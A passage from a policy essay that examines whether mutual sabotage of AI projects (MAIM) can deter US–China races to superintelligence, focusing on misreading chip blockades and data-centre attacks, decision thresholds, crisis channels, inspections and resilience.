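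Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from building superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They draw a red line at research in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. They expect this research to take months or years to reach superintelligence, so rivals would have time to react. They also think deterrence can work without exact lines. For example, American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be.

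The reply is partly right, because governments would fear a rival's superintelligence even if no one had proposed MAIM. The comparison with power grids is weaker, because a state that blacks out a city knows it has attacked someone, while a company that gradually hands its research to AI systems may not know when it has crossed a line. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this process may already have begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents.

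### Why the victim has to know the reason

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state that never learns who the saboteur was. They seem right that the state needn't know who sabotaged it, but it does seem to need to know why. MIRI defines deterrence as attaching a penalty to an action to make it less attractive. If a state will face the penalty whatever it does, the penalty gives it no reason to change course.

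Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing Taiwan's chips would do 100 units of damage to the United States. American officials see a 20% chance of losing them over the next few years even if American AI companies are cautious, because China might quarantine the island for political reasons. They put the chance at 30% if the companies automate AI research. Automating then carries an expected loss of 30 units, but caution would avoid only 10 of them, so the deterrent is worth 10 units. If the officials believe that China cares only about sovereignty, they will put both chances at 20%, and the deterrent will be worth nothing, however much damage a quarantine would do.

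For deterrence to work, the target has to recognise sabotage as a response to its AI work, and pressure on chips is a poor way to communicate that. Since 2010, governments have restricted chips or chip materials, or been blamed for doing so, in disputes over a fishing boat, a court ruling and a tariff, and wars have cut off neon and helium. A state that loses its chips therefore has many possible reasons to consider before AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that powerful states could block the supply chain for months or years, so a blockade would be a good way to slow a rival down, even though it would be a poor warning.

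Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf showed that attacks on data centres can be almost as hard to interpret as pressure on chip supply chains, especially in wartime. An attack would send the clearest message if it came a week after a private warning about a company's project to automate its research, shut down only the computing cluster used for that project, and left nearby ordinary cloud services running. But an attacker would need excellent intelligence to be so precise, and the attack would reveal how much the attacker knew.

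Secret sabotage, on the lower rungs of the ladder, may delay a project, but it can't serve as a warning. Training runs fail for many reasons, and engineers who find theirs going badly will suspect a bug. To deter, the saboteur has to admit what it did, at least in private, which means giving up the deniability that made secret sabotage attractive.

### How a misreading would unfold

A false alarm, in which a state misreads a rival's action as aimed at AI, can give the rival an AI-related motive that it didn't have before. Suppose Beijing begins inspecting Taiwan's cargo after a large American arms sale. Officials in Washington who have been expecting an attack on American AI notice that servers are stuck at Taoyuan airport. They disable a data centre in China, which they regard as a proportionate reply. Chinese leaders had not been thinking about AI, but now they see an attack on their AI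 industry in the middle of a dispute over Taiwan, and they conclude that Washington is making its bid for dominance.

A gentler response can also go wrong. If the inspections aren't aimed at AI and Washington offers to slow an AI project to get the servers moving, it gives something up and the inspections continue.

A miss is a failure to see that an action is aimed at AI. Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American company is about to hand its research over to AI systems. To warn Washington without starting a war, Beijing holds up exports of a chip-packaging material and blames environmental checks. American officials connect the delay to a recent tariff and offer to lower it, and the company goes ahead with its plan. Beijing concludes that Washington understood the warning and ignored it, so it escalates by attacking the cooling system of the company's largest data centre. To Washington,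 this looks like an unprovoked attack during trade talks that were going well.

A government that adopts MAIM should expect more attacks on AI, which raises its prior that any ambiguous case is aimed at AI. In the port example, the analyst began with a probability of 0.10 for compute denial and ended just under 0.30. If MAIM had made such attacks official policy, the analyst might have begun with 0.25, moving the extra 0.15 from unification, and the same evidence would have raised it to 0.56. The higher figure might be justified. But Beijing would still have all its earlier reasons to put pressure on Taiwan, and Washington would more often attribute inspections to AI when they were unrelated to it.

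Mistakes about pressure can also lead to mistakes about AI projects. An American government worried about Taiwan might stockpile a large number of chips, and Beijing could interpret this as preparation for an AI race, as the spies in Arnold's hypothetical interpreted China's stockpile.

### The nuclear precedent

Armed forces use some of the same satellites, radars and communications links for nuclear and conventional war. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) argues that this overlap could lead to a nuclear war that nobody intended. If China, in a conventional war, disabled an American early-warning satellite because it helped American defences intercept non-nuclear missiles, the United States would also lose some of its ability to detect a nuclear attack, and might conclude that China was preparing one. Acton calls this misinterpreted warning. In *For Better or for Worse*,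 Acton (2019) discusses the same danger across command and communications systems more generally, since an attack on shared equipment weakens nuclear command whatever the attacker intended.

Taiwan's factories are entangled in a similar way, since a blockade would stop processors for phones and for AI together.

Acton also describes a "damage-limitation window", in which a government may fear losing the systems it would need to limit the harm from a nuclear attack, and feel pressure to act while they still work. Similarly, a government that expected its lead in compute to shrink during a quarantine might rush a risky AI project to completion or break the quarantine by force.

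The comparison is reassuring in one respect. Leaders who suspect a nuclear attack may have minutes to decide, but a chip stoppage would harm AI only gradually, so Washington would have time to investigate and ask questions. The nuclear scenario is also theoretical, since no nuclear war has begun the way Acton fears.

Before Dvorkin, Topychkanov and colleagues set out Russian and Chinese views of entanglement for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, the debate had taken place almost entirely among Americans. Most of the published argument over MAIM also comes from American and European writers. This is a weakness because the scheme depends on how Chinese and American officials would interpret sabotage by the other side.

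### When to act on a suspicion

A government rarely has the luxury of certainty, so it needs a rule for acting on a probability. Let p be the probability that an action is aimed at AI. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning the extra harm from treating an ordinary dispute as an attack on AI, and let M be the cost of a miss. If the government treats the action as aimed at AI, its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If it treats the action as ordinary coercion, its expected loss is p × M. The first figure is smaller when

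p > F / (F + M)

With F = 30 and M = 70, the threshold is 0.30. In the port case, the two analysts put the probability of compute denial at 0.295 (before rounding) and 0.40, so under the rule, the first should wait and the second should respond.

The disagreement matters less than it seems. The table below shows the expected losses, along with those of a middle course in which the government rations its remaining chips, looks for other suppliers and privately asks Beijing what would end the inspections. Its assumed loss is 10 if the action isn't aimed at AI and 25 if it is.

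| Response | Expected loss at p = 0.295 | Expected loss at p = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat it as aimed at AI | 21.15 | 18.00 |
| Treat it as ordinary coercion | 20.65 | 28.00 |
| Middle course | 14.43 | 16.00 |

The first analyst is nearly indifferent between responding and waiting, while the second sees a large difference. Both should prefer the middle course, which has the lowest expected loss for any probability between about 0.18 and 0.44. A government that has prepared such an option can tolerate a lot of uncertainty about motive.

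The assumed harms need at least as much argument as the probability. If officials believe that losing the AI race would be a catastrophe and set M at 270 instead of 70, the threshold falls to 0.10. They would then retaliate as soon as leading-edge shipments stopped, when the probability had risen only from 0.10 to 0.11. A government that thinks more is at stake in AI will therefore require less evidence before it treats a disruption as an attack on AI.

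This is one reason the dispute over decisive strategic advantage matters in practice. James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely disarm a nuclear rival. The attack would be enormously complex, nobody could test it properly beforehand, and the defender could use decoys and keep critical systems off any network. If he is right, a miss is much less harmful than the MAIM proposal implies. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true.

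### Red lines, hotlines and inspections

Governments could reduce both errors by saying in advance what they would punish and how. If Beijing had declared that it would disrupt any project in which AI systems did all the research, and then attacked such a project, few people would attribute the attack to tariffs. A declaration would do less to clarify the motive for a quarantine of Taiwan, because Beijing would still have all its other motives. It could even supply a pretext, because once governments accept sabotage of dangerous AI projects as self-defence, a state that wants territory can claim to be defending itself against AI.

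Deterrence also depends on people passing the message on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are open to carefully designed deterrence, but they warn that someone may not "get the word" and expect any such regime to be temporary.

The United States and China have taken a first step towards talking during a crisis. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), to speed up work on military crisis communications. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising a channel for "SI incidents", since Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI", while the Chinese text says "AI incidents". Both evidently mean AI in general, but superintelligence has a much narrower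 meaning in the debate over MAIM. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that officials had earlier discussed sharing early warnings of AI threats.

A channel would help more with missed warnings than with false alarms. A state that sabotages a project as a warning wants its rival to understand, so it has good reason to explain itself truthfully. A denial is less conclusive. If Beijing denied an AI motive, the port inspections would probably not be a warning about AI, but they could still be a quiet attempt to keep chips from American companies, which Beijing would also deny. The channel would also help only if officials thought to use it. Customs inspections in Kaohsiung don't look like an AI incident, which may be why Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking.

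Inspections would give each side the better evidence about the other's AI projects that Arnold thinks is missing. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest methods such as verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same volume as Fearon and Mueller, are doubtful about ordinary arms control because civilian and military AI are so hard to tell apart. They propose that leading states and companies agree to mark military systems, for instance with distinct hardware. Inspecting a data centre would reveal little about why a coast guard had stopped a ship, but it could help indirectly. A government that knows a rival's inspectors found nothing alarming has less reason to think that the rival is attacking its AI.

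MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of compute in one place. Factories and large data centres are easier to watch than algorithms, so violations would be clearer. But this also moves enforcement to the chip supply chain, where a punishment is hardest to distinguish from a trade dispute. MIRI's version would therefore need public rules, and probably a treaty, more than the original proposal does.

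### Promising restraint

A state ahead in AI could give its rivals less reason for sabotage by convincing them that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this, and find that most costly signals work badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoiding a preventive war is worth 40 to an American government that sincerely intends restraint. A government that secretly plans to dominate its rivals would gain the same 40, plus another 200 from dominating them. It would therefore accept any sunk cost that the sincere government would. In Spence's example, the able student found the degree easier to earn, but here the dishonest government has more to gain from the signal, so sending it proves nothing. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

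Tying hands is more promising in theory, because the penalty falls only on a government that breaks its promise. In this example the penalty would have to exceed 200, and ordinary audience costs probably wouldn't. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and foreign disapproval would matter even less. A sacrifice that looks large today may also look trivial to a government that AI has made far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. They see some hope in reducible costs, such as valuable assets that a government places in escrow and recovers only by keeping its promise, but governments have almost no experience with such arrangements.

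The type-shift problem is that leaders are replaced and change their minds. It is worse than usual with AI, because even a sincere president may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. Regular diplomacy helps a little by giving rivals fresh evidence of a state's intentions.

Patell and Guest also consider making domination impossible. Developers could include respect for other countries' sovereignty in their models' behavior guidelines and train the models to refuse to help with conquest. But nobody can yet make such refusals fully reliable, and rivals would also need to be confident that no other powerful model was hidden.

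They conclude that several weak measures together might still be enough, because a rival only needs enough confidence in American restraint to think that attacking would be worse than waiting. Partial reassurance also makes ordinary disputes easier to interpret. If China worried less about American AI, it would be less likely to have AI in mind when it stopped a ship. The weakness is that Beijing would have to judge Washington's intentions, which is as hard as the judgment Washington faces over the ports.

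### Riding out an attack

Mueller groups the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into denial, punishment, and reassurance. Denial, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed, depends least on reading the rival correctly. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a strategy around denial in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying either to win the race or to slow it down. Mazarr's similar proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal promises by Washington and Beijing not to attack each other's AI progress. He would disperse and conceal some parts of the AI infrastructure, defend and harden others, and keep spare capacity.

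In the decision rule, resilience lowers M, the harm from a miss. If spare chips and alternative suppliers cut M from 70 to 20, the threshold rises from 0.30 to 30 / 50, or 0.60. The two analysts' estimates in the port case, 0.295 and 0.40, would then both fall below the threshold, so both analysts would advise treating the inspections as ordinary coercion. If the pressure turned out to be aimed at AI, that advice would be wrong, but the harm would be tolerable.

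Resilience conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on projects remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardens its development while refusing negotiations and ignoring smaller acts of sabotage, other states will have ample proof of its belligerence. But hardening alone is weak evidence of a bid for dominance, because projects have many other reasons to harden. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority. The group also wanted tamper-proof hardware to protect models. A company might follow this advice only to prevent theft, yet a government committed to MAIM could think it was preparing a bid for dominance.

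A chip stoppage is also harder to withstand than the loss of a data centre, because a data centre's customers can move elsewhere. Chipmakers got through the helium shortage by using stocks and other suppliers, but no other company could quickly replace TSMC's leading-edge output. The United States would have to stockpile chips and build factories years before it knew whether anyone would cut off the supply, and Beijing would be watching it do so.
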